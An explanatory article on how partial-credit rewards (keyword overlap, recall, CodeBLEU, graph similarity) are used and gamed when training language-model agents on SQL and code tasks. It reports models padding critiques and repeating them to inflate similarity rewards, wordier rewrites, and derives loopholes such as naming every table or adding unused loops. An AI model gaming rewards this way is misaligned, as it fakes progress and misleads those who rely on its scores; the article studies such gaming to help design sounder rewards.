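# How partial-credit rewards are gamed when language-model agents are trained

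## How rewards train an agent, and why designers add partial credit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers use it to train language-model agents, which write and run code, query databases or call other software to finish a task. The score, or reward, comes from a program or another model, and its design largely determines what the agent learns to do. The simplest design rewards only a finished, correct result. An agent early in training may almost never produce one, so many designers also give partial credit, a reward between zero and full marks for an attempt that shows some sign of progress. But an agent can often get partial credit without coming any closer to a solution, and training then makes it more likely to do so.

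### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible outputs and actions. In each round of training, a program draws a task from a training set, and the policy makes several complete attempts at it, called *rollouts*, which include any use of tools. The rollouts differ because the policy samples its words at random according to their probabilities. A reward function scores each rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the worse-scoring ones less so. In this basic setup, the policy receives only the scores, without any demonstration of how to do better.

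Much of the work on partial credit concerns two kinds of task. One is text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The policy receives the question and the schema, a list of the database's tables and columns. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) runs the candidate query and a stored correct query (the reference answer) on the same database and gives full reward only if the results match. The share of queries that pass is the *execution accuracy*.

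Researchers mostly measure text-to-SQL performance on two collections, BIRD and Spider. BIRD, which *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface* (2023) introduced, holds 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases. Spider also covers a broad range of databases, and Pourreza and colleagues used it to test how a model trained on BIRD performs on unfamiliar data. Models still have room to improve on BIRD. Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, while BIRD's own leaderboard puts data engineers and database students at 92.96%.

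The other task is code generation. The policy writes a program, and the reward comes from unit tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare its output with the expected output.

An *outcome-verified reward* is one that a program gives only after confirming the end result. The check can be wrong in two ways. A *false accept* gives full reward to a wrong attempt, for example when a query with a faulty condition happens to return the right rows from this particular database, or when no unit test covers the case that the code gets wrong. A *false reject* gives no reward to a correct attempt, typically because the reference answer is wrong. False rejects are a practical worry in text-to-SQL. Before training on BIRD's 9,428 training pairs, Pourreza and colleagues removed every pair that two other language models both flagged as incorrect, leaving 8,026. Some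 of those flags may have been wrong, but dropping 15% of the data suggests that the researchers had little trust in the stored answers.

### From scores to an update

Most of the experiments on partial credit use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The usual method before it, PPO, trained a second model alongside the policy, often of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each rollout with the others in its group. For a rollout with reward r, the *advantage* is

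A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. GRPO also caps the incentive to move far in a single step and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

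If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds and earns 1 while the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. The success therefore gets a strong push upwards, and the seven failures together get an equal push downwards. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for rewards of 0 and 1. With k successes among G rollouts, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has −√(k/(G − k)).

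| Successes in a group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

These values use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one less than that number gives 2.47 for the success and −0.35 for each failure when only one rollout succeeds. *OR Else* (2026) also points out that the results depend on this convention.

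The first and last rows matter more than the convention. If all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. Implementations either define the result as zero or add a small constant to the bottom. Either way, the rewards don't update the policy, even though generating and scoring the eight attempts took compute.

### When every attempt fails

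*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents one such group in detail. An agent with access to a code interpreter failed all eight of its attempts at a problem. Four attempts reached the 8,192-token limit without calling the interpreter, and a fifth ended after a single failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the eight-turn limit and settled on an algorithm with a specific design error. All eight scored zero under an outcome-verified reward, although a human teacher would have given different advice for each kind of failure.

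How often this happens depends on p, the policy's chance of success in one rollout. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that a group of G contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

If each rollout has a p = 0.2 chance of success, about 97% of groups of 16 contain at least one success, so the agent can learn from nearly every group. At p = 0.02 the figure falls to about 28%, and the agent learns nothing from almost three groups in four. Using 64 rollouts per question, as in the DeepSeekMath experiments, would raise the figure at p = 0.02 to 73% but take four times the computation. At p = 0.001, only about 6% of groups would contain a success even with 64 rollouts.

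Tasks can also be too easy, since a group of eight successes carries no signal either. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when the success probability p is between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups contain both successes and failures and are therefore informative, a figure that matches groups of eight.

The formula overstates how often a group will contain a success if p is an average over tasks of differing difficulty. Suppose the current policy cannot solve half the tasks and solves the other half 40% of the time. The average is 0.2, for which the formula gives a success in 97% of groups of 16, but the true figure is about 50% because groups on the impossible tasks never contain one. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in practice in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems in groups of four. Its average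 accuracy of about 25% implied that 32% of groups would carry no signal because all four answers would score the same. In 800 groups logged from one training run, 69% carried none, with 55% all failures and another 14.5% all successes. Training in groups of four raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, while training in groups of eight for the same number of steps raised it to 81.7%. This is good evidence that the model was held back by the lack of contrast within groups and not by some other defect. It is also evidence that designers can address sparse rewards without partial credit, in this case by using larger groups.

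Learning is also slow when successes occur but are rare. Phan and colleagues proved that the strength of the correctness signal in GRPO's average update shrinks at least in proportion to p as p approaches zero. In their simulation, plain GRPO learned the easy problems and made no progress on the hard ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This correlation doesn't establish that the failed problems cause the poor performance, because a weaker model will fail every rollout on more problems, whatever the cause of its weakness.

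The problem is worse on long tasks. If an agent must get 20 steps right and has an independent 0.9 probability of getting each one right, it finishes correctly about 12% of the time. With 40 steps, that falls to about 1.5%. When an attempt does succeed, GRPO gives every token in it the same credit, whether the token belongs to a wasted step or the decisive one.

### The case for partial credit

An outcome-verified reward on a hard task is *sparse*, meaning that most attempts score zero. A *dense* reward differs between most attempts, so GRPO can compare attempts even in a group where none succeeds. A dense reward that scores individual steps can also indicate which part of a long rollout was good. Pourreza and colleagues make this argument for SQL. With a sparse reward, a query that joins the right tables but gets one condition wrong scores the same zero as a nonsensical query, so the policy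 can't learn that the first was nearly correct.

They tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model whose execution accuracy on BIRD was 58.73% before training. Training on the execution result alone raised it to 62.32%, and adding their whole set of partial rewards raised it to 64.01%. Partial credit therefore added about 1.7 points to the 3.6 gained from the outcome reward alone. This is a modest gain, and the comparison rests on a single figure for each mix of rewards. The model was also right more than half the time before training. Sparse rewards are the biggest problem when the chance of success, p, is close to zero, so tasks of that kind would test the argument better.

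Suppose the designer had given a small reward for each working call to the code interpreter in the eight failed rollouts. The three that kept using the interpreter would have scored higher than the others, so the update would have had a direction. It would have pushed the agent to call the interpreter more, even though all three rollouts got the problem wrong. More calls might eventually have led to a correct answer, but the reward doesn't guarantee that.

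### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A reward for interpreter calls is a *proxy reward*, because it rewards something that tends to accompany success but is not success itself. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted. The term does not imply that the model intends to do this, since training reinforces whatever scored well.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this into a formal definition based on comparison with a base policy, which for a language model would usually be the model before this round of training. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base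 policy did.

Their traffic simulation shows both halves of the definition. A few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After training on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, but the cars behind the blockade waited indefinitely, and the true reward dropped from −2,280 to −57,380. The definition's threshold is strict, however. An agent that learned to collect more partial credit while its execution accuracy stayed the same would not count as hacking, but most designers would still say that it had gamed the reward.

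A partial-credit score that correlates with success before training can stop doing so during training. In ordinary attempts, the score and success mostly share a cause. A model that has understood the question tends to pick the right tables and return the right rows, so picking the right tables is a fair sign that the rows are right. But training reinforces anything that raises the score. If some kind of output raises it more easily than understanding does, the policy drifts towards that output, which was too rare before training to affect the correlation much. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the same pattern, in which a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, and strong optimisation then pushes the policy into unusual outputs where the proxy is a poor guide. GRPO can speed up the drift, because when no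 rollout in a group is correct, the one with the most partial credit gets a positive advantage, however small that credit is.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that it is nearly impossible in general to find a proxy that is safe under any amount of training. They called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give the same reward for everything. But a given training run may never come near the policies that raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, so being hackable in principle is no reason to reject a proxy. The risk depends on how easily a policy can raise the proxy without solving the task, and on whether training is likely to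 find a way to do so. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, add that each extra reward term gives the policy one more thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they give it fewer.

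## Scoring shared keywords, table names and word sequences

The partial credit that is easiest to compute compares the text of an attempt with the text of the reference answer and rewards whatever the two share. It takes a few lines of code and needs no database or second model. It is also dense, since two different queries seldom share exactly the same amount with the reference. *Progress-SQL* (2026), which reviews text-to-SQL rewards before proposing its own, lists overlap in tables and columns and overlap in two-word sequences among those in use. However, changing one word can change a query's result, and most questions have several correct queries that look quite different from each other, while an overlap score measures resemblance to just one of them.

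### The formulas

Each score treats a query as a set of items, which may be tokens (in this section, whole words, numbers and symbols), table and column names, or sequences of neighbouring tokens. Let C be the set of items in the candidate query and R the set in the reference answer. |C| is the number of items in C, C ∩ R is the set of items in both, and C ∪ R is the set of items in at least one.

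- Recall = |C ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference's items that the candidate contains.
- Precision = |C ∩ R| / |C|, the share of the candidate's items that the reference contains.
- F1 = 2 |C ∩ R| / (|C| + |R|), the harmonic mean of recall and precision.
- Jaccard similarity = |C ∩ R| / |C ∪ R|, the shared items as a fraction of all the items in play.

F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the two always rank attempts in the same order. F1 gives partial matches higher scores.

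A set of single tokens ignores word order, so a scrambled copy of the correct query would get full marks. Pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, capture some of the order. *Reasoning-Table* (2025), a study of training models to reason about tables, splits both queries into tokens, puts SQL keywords into a standard form, collects every pair of neighbours and takes the Jaccard similarity of the two collections.

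Stoisser, Martell and Fauqueur (2025), in *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning*, used a different score, based on the longest unbroken stretch of text that appears in both queries. The score is 2L / (c + r), where L is the length of that stretch and c and r are the lengths of the queries, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Stoisser and colleagues counted characters, but counting tokens works the same way and is easier by hand.

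### A worked example

Suppose a database has a table of customers, with a unique id and a city for each, and a table of orders, with an order_id, a customer_id and an order_year. The question is how many customers in Oslo placed an order in 2025. The reference answer is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT id) FROM customers JOIN orders
ON id = customer_id WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND order_year = 2025
```

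One attempt copies this exactly but leaves out DISTINCT:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(id) FROM customers JOIN orders
ON id = customer_id WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND order_year = 2025
```

This version counts orders instead of customers. Someone in Oslo who ordered three times in 2025 adds three to the total, so the answer is wrong as soon as any such customer has a second order. Another attempt uses a subquery, a query nested inside another:

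```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND id IN
(SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE order_year = 2025)
```

This attempt is correct because its inner query lists everyone who ordered in 2025, and its outer query counts each Oslo customer on that list once.

Each word, number and symbol in the queries is one token, except brackets and quotation marks, which are dropped. Capitalization is ignored, and a name such as customer_id is a single token. The reference has 20 tokens (17 distinct) and 19 bigrams, the near copy has 19 tokens (16 distinct) and 18 bigrams, and the subquery version has 20 tokens (16 distinct) and 19 bigrams.

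Dropping DISTINCT removes two of the reference's bigrams, "count distinct" and "distinct id", and creates one new one, "count id". The near copy and the reference therefore share 17 of 20 bigrams (19 + 18 − 17), a Jaccard similarity of 0.85. The subquery version shares only 8 of 30, a similarity of 0.27: "select count", "from customers", "where city", "city =", "= oslo", "oslo and", "order_year =" and "= 2025". The near copy's longest match with the reference is 17 consecutive tokens, from "id" to the end, which gives 34/39. The subquery version's longest match is the five tokens "where city = oslo and", which gives 10/40.

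| Score | Near copy without DISTINCT (wrong) | Subquery (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, single tokens | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Precision, single tokens | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1, single tokens | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Jaccard, single tokens | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Jaccard, tables and columns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard, bigrams | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Longest matching string | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The wrong query scores higher on every row except tables and columns, where the two queries tie. The gaps are widest for the scores that depend on word order, because the subquery version uses mostly the same words in a different order. A different rule for splitting the text would change the numbers slightly but not the ranking.

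Stoisser and colleagues also used a reward of 1 / (x + 1), where x is a language model's count of the textual changes needed to turn the attempt into the reference. They called this an execution-based reward, although it doesn't involve running any queries. The near copy needs one change and would earn 0.5. If the model counts tokens, the subquery version needs more than ten changes and would earn less than 0.1.

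Other small mistakes, like the missing DISTINCT, also leave the score high. If the query joins the tables on order_id instead of customer_id, it matches customers to unrelated orders, yet its bigram similarity is still 17/21, or 0.81. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that bigram rewards in general barely separate right join conditions from wrong ones, because the two differ by so few tokens. It also estimates how far various rewards separate queries that contain a given kind of error from queries that do not, on a scale where zero means no separation. Adding a set of partial rewards to an execution reward raised the estimate only from 0.31 to 0.34 for join errors, and from 0.35 to 0.48 for errors in choosing tables and columns. These estimates are based on published error counts for four systems that use prompting, not on a training run, so they are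 a guide to what such rewards can detect.

### Why recall is the easiest to game

Recall divides the number of matches by the size of the reference, which the policy can't change. Adding an item to an attempt can't reduce the number of matches, so recall never falls as an attempt gets longer. A policy that doesn't know which items belong in the answer can include all of them. In the other formulas, the denominator at least depends on the length of the attempt.

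Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ReEx-SQL*, used a recall score of this kind. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that runs exploratory queries on the database while it reasons, and one of its five reward terms is for "entities", meaning tables and columns:

entity score = |entities in both queries| / |entities in the reference|

A query that names every table and column in the database therefore earns full marks on this term, whatever the question. The Oslo reference uses six entities. In a database with 40, a query that named them all would have a recall of 6/6 but a Jaccard similarity of only 6/40, or 0.15. This is a deduction from the formula, and nothing in Dai and colleagues' results suggests that their model did it. Removing the entity term lowered execution accuracy on BIRD from 60.9% to 57.8%, so the term was helping in their setting.

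The other reward terms probably explain why. In the configuration they used for that comparison, the entity term was worth at most 0.8, while a query earned 1.5 for running without an error and another 1.5 for returning the right result. Padding that spoiled a correct result would therefore have lost more reward than it gained. That protection is weaker when the policy can't find the right result, because a padded query then loses nothing as long as it still runs. Schema rewards did less well in at least one paper, *TRUST-SQL* (2026), where an all-or-nothing reward for the right tables and columns, given whether or not the query worked, led to the lowest accuracy of the variants compared, at 52.7%.

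A model has also learned to exploit recall outside SQL. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers, write critiques of them and say which was better. Rewarding only the final verdict worked poorly, since a model can guess the better answer and still give bad reasons. So they added a reward for similarity between the model's critiques and a human reviewer's, using another language model to match the points. Their first version used recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its scores on separate benchmarks fell.

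Before choosing a formula, Wang and colleagues compared several on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as sound or unsound. Recall over all the critiques, with the strongest matching model, agreed with the labels 94% of the time, the best result of any method they tried. F1 over the same critiques agreed 86% of the time. So the formula that was most accurate on ordinary critiques was also the one that failed in training. Both results can hold because the labelled critiques came from models that had never been rewarded for padding. The paper reports that benchmark scores declined but not by how much, so the case shows that this kind of gaming happens but gives little evidence of how much damage it does.

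A critique is also easier to pad than a SQL query, because free text can always take another sentence, while a query with 34 unnecessary columns still has to be valid and will usually return the wrong rows.

### What precision and length penalties repair

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which penalizes padding, but less than it might seem. If an attempt has an F1 of 0.5, adding one more item raises the expected score whenever the item has more than a 25% chance of being in the reference. In general the threshold is half the current F1, and for Jaccard similarity it is almost the same. F1 therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards reasonable ones, and the threshold is lowest when the attempt is poor, as most attempts are early in training. Precision alone would be no better than recall alone, because the policy could then submit a single safe word. For example, an attempt consisting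 only of "SELECT" has perfect precision against the Oslo reference.

F1 did not end the gaming. In longer runs with F1-based similarity, Wang and colleagues found that the model repeated identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and the similarity reward rose implausibly while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The scorer probably counted each repetition as a separate match. If so, one sound critique and one unsound one would give a precision of 1/2, but nine copies of the sound one with the unsound one would give 9/10. They fixed this by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Repetition doesn't raise the score in the SQL formulas above, because they compare sets, which count duplicates only once.

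Another repair is to penalise length directly. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a short-video search engine. Its reward came from a learned relevance model rather than a count of shared words, but wordier rewrites still scored better, and the policy learned to produce them. Several months into continuous training, the team began multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks once a rewrite passes a target length, and shrinks further if it reaches the length limit. The penalty is small for any single rewrite but adds up when the policy drifts towards long ones.

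Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, put a penalty on both sides. Their model reads another language model's internal activity and lists the instructions that the other model is following. The reward is

coverage − 0.4 × (share of unsupported items) − length penalty

where coverage is recall over the true instructions. With n true instructions, a list of between 0.5n and 1.5n items incurs no length penalty, and each item beyond either limit costs 0.15. The upper limit is there to stop the policy from padding its list with paraphrases of instructions it has already found. The lower one stops it from folding many instructions into one vague item to avoid being caught with a false one.

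Suppose there are six true instructions and the model lists five of them plus a false one. Coverage is 5/6, the unsupported share is 1/6, and the reward is about 0.77. If the model then repeats three of its correct items, the unsupported share drops to 1/9 and the reward rises to about 0.79. Nine items is still within the limit, so there is no penalty, but a tenth would lower the reward to 0.64. The penalty therefore doesn't remove the incentive to pad, but it keeps the gain from padding very small.

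Precision terms and length penalties don't help with the near copy in the Oslo example. They lower the scores of attempts that contain too much or too little text, but the near copy has perfect single-token precision and is only one token shorter than the reference, which any sensible length limit would allow. It lacks the one word that matters, and the formulas give that word the same weight as any other.

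Scoring each clause separately helps a little. Stoisser and colleagues also computed a token F1 for parts of the query such as SELECT, WHERE and GROUP BY. Not counting the keyword itself, the near copy's SELECT clause has two of the reference's three tokens. That gives an F1 of 0.8, so the omission lowers the score more than it did across the whole query. But the correct subquery version gets only 0.4 on the same clause.

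### What happened when researchers trained on overlap

The example shows that overlap can rank a wrong query above a right one, but not how often that happens or whether a model trained partly on overlap ends up worse. Queries that look like the reference may well be closer to correct on average, in which case the reward would help despite its mistakes.

Stoisser and colleagues report some evidence for and against string matching as a reward. They tested their rewards separately and in combination on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and string matching was the best single reward. They attributed this to its being continuous, which helped early learning, but added that relying on it alone could hurt performance later in training. Their figures are hard to rely on, though. With string matching as the only reward, one model fell from 9.5% on BIRD before reinforcement learning to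 9.1% after it, while the other rose from 4.7% to 8.2%. And because they lacked full access to the databases, they had a language model judge whether each query was correct instead of running it.

*Reasoning-SQL*, by Pourreza and colleagues, is the better test because it measured accuracy by executing the queries and added the reward terms one at a time. Its reward is a weighted sum of six terms.

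| Term | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 3 | The same result as the reference query |
| Judge | 2 | A language model's rating of a wrong query; a correct query gets full marks |
| Syntax | 1 | Running without an error |
| Schema | 1 | Jaccard similarity of tables and columns |
| Word sequences | 1 | Jaccard similarity of bigrams |
| Format | 1 | Putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags |

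A query can earn at most 9 points. In the Oslo example, assuming correct formatting, the subquery version would earn 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.27 + 1 = 8.27. The near copy would earn 3.85 plus up to 2 from the judge, for a maximum of 5.85. The execution term puts the subquery version back above the near copy. Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights to prevent any wrong query from outscoring a correct one.

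Overlap can still steer training when every attempt is correct. Suppose three rollouts in a group of six reproduce the reference and three use the subquery. An outcome-verified reward would give all six the same score and produce no update. Under the weighted sum, the first three earn 9 and the others 8.27. The standard GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had been right and half wrong. The pseudo-code for *Reasoning-SQL* subtracts the mean without dividing, which shrinks the advantages to +0.37 and −0.37. Either way, the policy learns to write queries in the style of the reference answers. The judge's scores push the same way on wrong queries, since its instructions include a preference for joins over nested SELECT statements. This may be harmless, and some organisations would welcome a uniform style, but it is unrelated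 to whether the answer is right.

Pourreza and colleagues trained for three passes over the 8,026 BIRD pairs left after their filtering, with six rollouts per question. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first cut each schema down to the parts that looked relevant, and during training the researchers put back anything the reference query needed. The table gives the results for their 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns show average similarities to the reference queries, as percentages.

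| Training reward | Schema similarity | Bigram similarity | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 91.57 | 56.09 | 58.73 |
| Execution | 92.17 | 57.62 | 62.32 |
| + syntax | 92.17 | 58.34 | 62.84 |
| + schema | 92.95 | 58.34 | 63.10 |
| + word sequences | 92.85 | 62.26 | 63.75 |
| + judge (all rewards) | 92.91 | 61.18 | 64.01 |

Each term raises accuracy, so partial credit helped in this setting. The schema term had little to improve, since the model already chose nearly the right tables and columns from a trimmed schema. Bigram similarity had more room to improve, and the word-sequence term raised it by 3.92 points and accuracy by 0.65.

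The word-sequence term mostly raised similarity and improved accuracy only a little, whereas the execution reward raised accuracy by 3.59 points and bigram similarity by only 1.53. Adding the judge then lowered similarity by about a point while accuracy rose slightly. So similarity and accuracy don't always rise together, as one would expect when similarity is a proxy for accuracy.

This is not evidence of reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because accuracy never fell below its starting level. On Spider, the model trained with all the rewards scored 78.72%, up from 77.85% before training, while a version trained to imitate the reference queries directly dropped to 68.08%. These results are also evidence against the model having merely learned to imitate the wording of BIRD's reference queries.

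But the experiment can't show that overlap rewards are safe, or even that the gain is reliable. Pourreza and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds. BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions, so the 0.65-point gain from the word-sequence term is 10 questions, and the whole gain from partial credit is 26. A single accuracy figure on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of that noise, and the steady rise down the table is reassuring, but a second set of runs could plausibly reorder the middle rows.

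Training for three passes over 8,026 questions may also be too short for gaming to appear. The critique-writing model began repeating itself only late in extended training. Pourreza and colleagues did notice that their model improved first on the easy formatting rewards and only afterwards on the task itself. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues note that a competing system, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, deliberately omits partial rewards because of concerns about unstable training.

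Because the model started at almost 59% accuracy, it is also a poor test of whether overlap rewards can get learning started. Pourreza and colleagues trained a weaker model, with 3 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose from 45.17% to 58.67% with all the rewards. But they compared the different mixes of rewards only on the 7-billion-parameter model.

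## Scoring structural similarity to a reference answer

Keyword scores penalise a correct answer for using different words from the reference. Structural scores are meant to fix this by comparing how operations are nested and where each value comes from. Renaming a variable or changing the layout lowers the score little or not at all. But the score still measures resemblance to one stored answer, and two programs with the same structure can do different things.

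### Syntax trees and data-flow graphs

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest. In the tree for `price * (1 + tax)`, the multiplication is at the top. One branch leads to `price` and the other to the addition, which branches to `1` and `tax`. The end points, `price`, `1` and `tax`, are the tree's leaves. A subtree is any node together with everything below it. To compare two programs, a scoring function can list the subtrees of each and count the ones they share.

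A data-flow graph records where values come from. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the second gets its value from the first. The line `y = x + 1` creates an arrow from x to y.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combined both with word overlap in a single score:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × tree match + δ × data-flow match

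BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short candidates. The weighted version uses single words and counts the programming language's keywords five times as heavily as other words. The tree match is the share of the reference's subtrees that the candidate also contains. The data-flow match is calculated the same way from the arrows. After trying several sets of weights, Ren and colleagues recommended 0.1 for each BLEU term and 0.4 for each structural term.

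The metric removes the leaves from the syntax trees before comparing them, so that variable names don't affect the tree match. This can hide errors. In one of the paper's examples, a function that should return the mean of a list returns the wrong variable, yet its tree match is 100 out of 100 and its BLEU score is 95. The data-flow term is meant to catch such errors, since the returned value now comes from a different variable.

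Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to compare whole code-writing systems, and they tested it that way. Its scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.98 with programmers' ratings on three tasks, but each correlation rests on only three or four systems, and plain BLEU reached at least 0.92. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) tested six scores, including CodeBLEU, on a set of short Python tasks. None reliably identified the system that developers preferred when the systems' scores differed by less than five points out of 100. Scoring is harder still in training, because GRPO uses the reward to rank several attempts by one model at the same task.

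### One wrong operator and one different algorithm

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the reference answer is:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

One attempt copies this but has a minus sign in the loop, so it returns −6 instead of 6 when n is 3:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
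        s = s - i
    return s
```

Another attempt uses a formula, which is correct for every positive n and much faster when n is large:

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

For simple counting, the tree here has one node for each function, assignment, loop, call, arithmetic operation and return statement. The reference has eight nodes and therefore eight subtrees. Its data-flow graph has four arrows: from n to i, from i to s, from s to itself, and from s to the returned value.

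| Share of the reference that matches | Minus sign (wrong) | Formula (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtrees, leaves removed | 8/8 = 1.00 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| Data-flow arrows | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0/4 = 0.00 |
| Subtrees, operators kept | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| Single nodes and parent-child pairs, operators kept | 13/15 = 0.87 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Text similarity | 0.99 | 0.40 |

CodeBLEU's parser stores operators such as + as leaves, so the mistake is dropped from the comparison along with the variable names. The data-flow graph doesn't show it either, because s still gets its value from s and i. A scorer that keeps the operators detects the change and marks down every subtree that contains the minus sign, up to the whole function. Counting single nodes and parent-child pairs limits the mismatch to one node and one pair. The last row uses a tool from Python's standard library that finds the longest stretch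 of text the two programs share, repeats the search on either side of it, and divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length. In every row, the broken program scores much higher than the correct one.

Training on scores like these can go wrong in three ways, which need different remedies. The first is penalising a correct alternative, as the low score for the formula does. If a group of rollouts contains both programs and similarity is the only reward, GRPO pushes the policy towards the broken one. A better comparison or several reference answers would help.

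Gaming is a separate problem, and the remedy is to close the loophole. The minus sign is not gaming in itself, since a model can easily make that mistake by accident. But CodeBLEU's structural terms have an obvious loophole, because they are recall scores and extra code can't lower them. If the formula program also ran the reference's loop and ignored the result, its subtree score would rise from 1/8 to 6/8. The policy can't see the reference, but it could learn that loops of this kind are common. (This follows from the formula and is not something Ren and colleagues observed.)

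A score can also be merely a weak signal. If similarity has little to do with correctness among the attempts in a group, the updates point in roughly random directions. Training then wastes computing time without teaching the policy any particular bad habit, and the remedy is a more informative signal. Any of the three problems can lead to a disappointing test result after training, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

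### Putting queries into a standard form first

Database software already includes tools that rewrite an SQL query into an equivalent one, and these can reduce the penalty on correct alternatives. *Graph-Reward-SQL* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one such tool, Apache Calcite. Calcite turns a query into a tree of operations, such as joining two tables or filtering rows, then reorders the operations and simplifies the clauses. Queries that are written differently can therefore end up with similar trees.

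Weng and colleagues add data-flow arrows to each tree and pass the resulting graphs to a small neural network with about 4 million parameters. The network exchanges information between neighbouring nodes and between corresponding parts of the two graphs, and finally reduces each graph to a list of numbers. If d is the distance between the two lists, the reward is

max(0, 1 − d)

A query with a syntax error gets −1, and one that Calcite can't convert gets −0.6.

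The network learned from pairs of queries labeled as equivalent or not. Its first version, from earlier work, produced worse policies than an execution reward did. Weng and colleagues checked cases where the network and execution disagreed, and wrote 3,397 new training pairs to cover the errors they found. The largest group, 1,094 pairs, changed a comparison operator, for instance from > to >=. Another 566 pairs swapped AND and OR. So even a learned comparison of graphs had trouble with single-operator changes until Weng and colleagues trained it on examples of them.

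They avoided executing the queries for three reasons. A wrong query can pass, for instance when it has > instead of >= and no row falls exactly on the limit. Execution is also slow, taking 1.088 seconds per query against 0.023 for the network, and it requires a working database for every training question.

The table gives their results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaged over Spider and BIRD. For Spider, the accuracy measure runs each query on many altered copies of the database, which catches most incorrect queries that would otherwise be accepted. For BIRD, it uses only the original database.

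| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised warm-up) | 35.52 |
| Syntax trees | 36.24 |
| Calcite trees | 38.77 |
| Execution | 41.25 |
| Graph network | 41.90 |
| Execution + syntax trees | 39.41 |
| Execution + graph network | 42.38 |
| Execution + Calcite trees | 43.53 |

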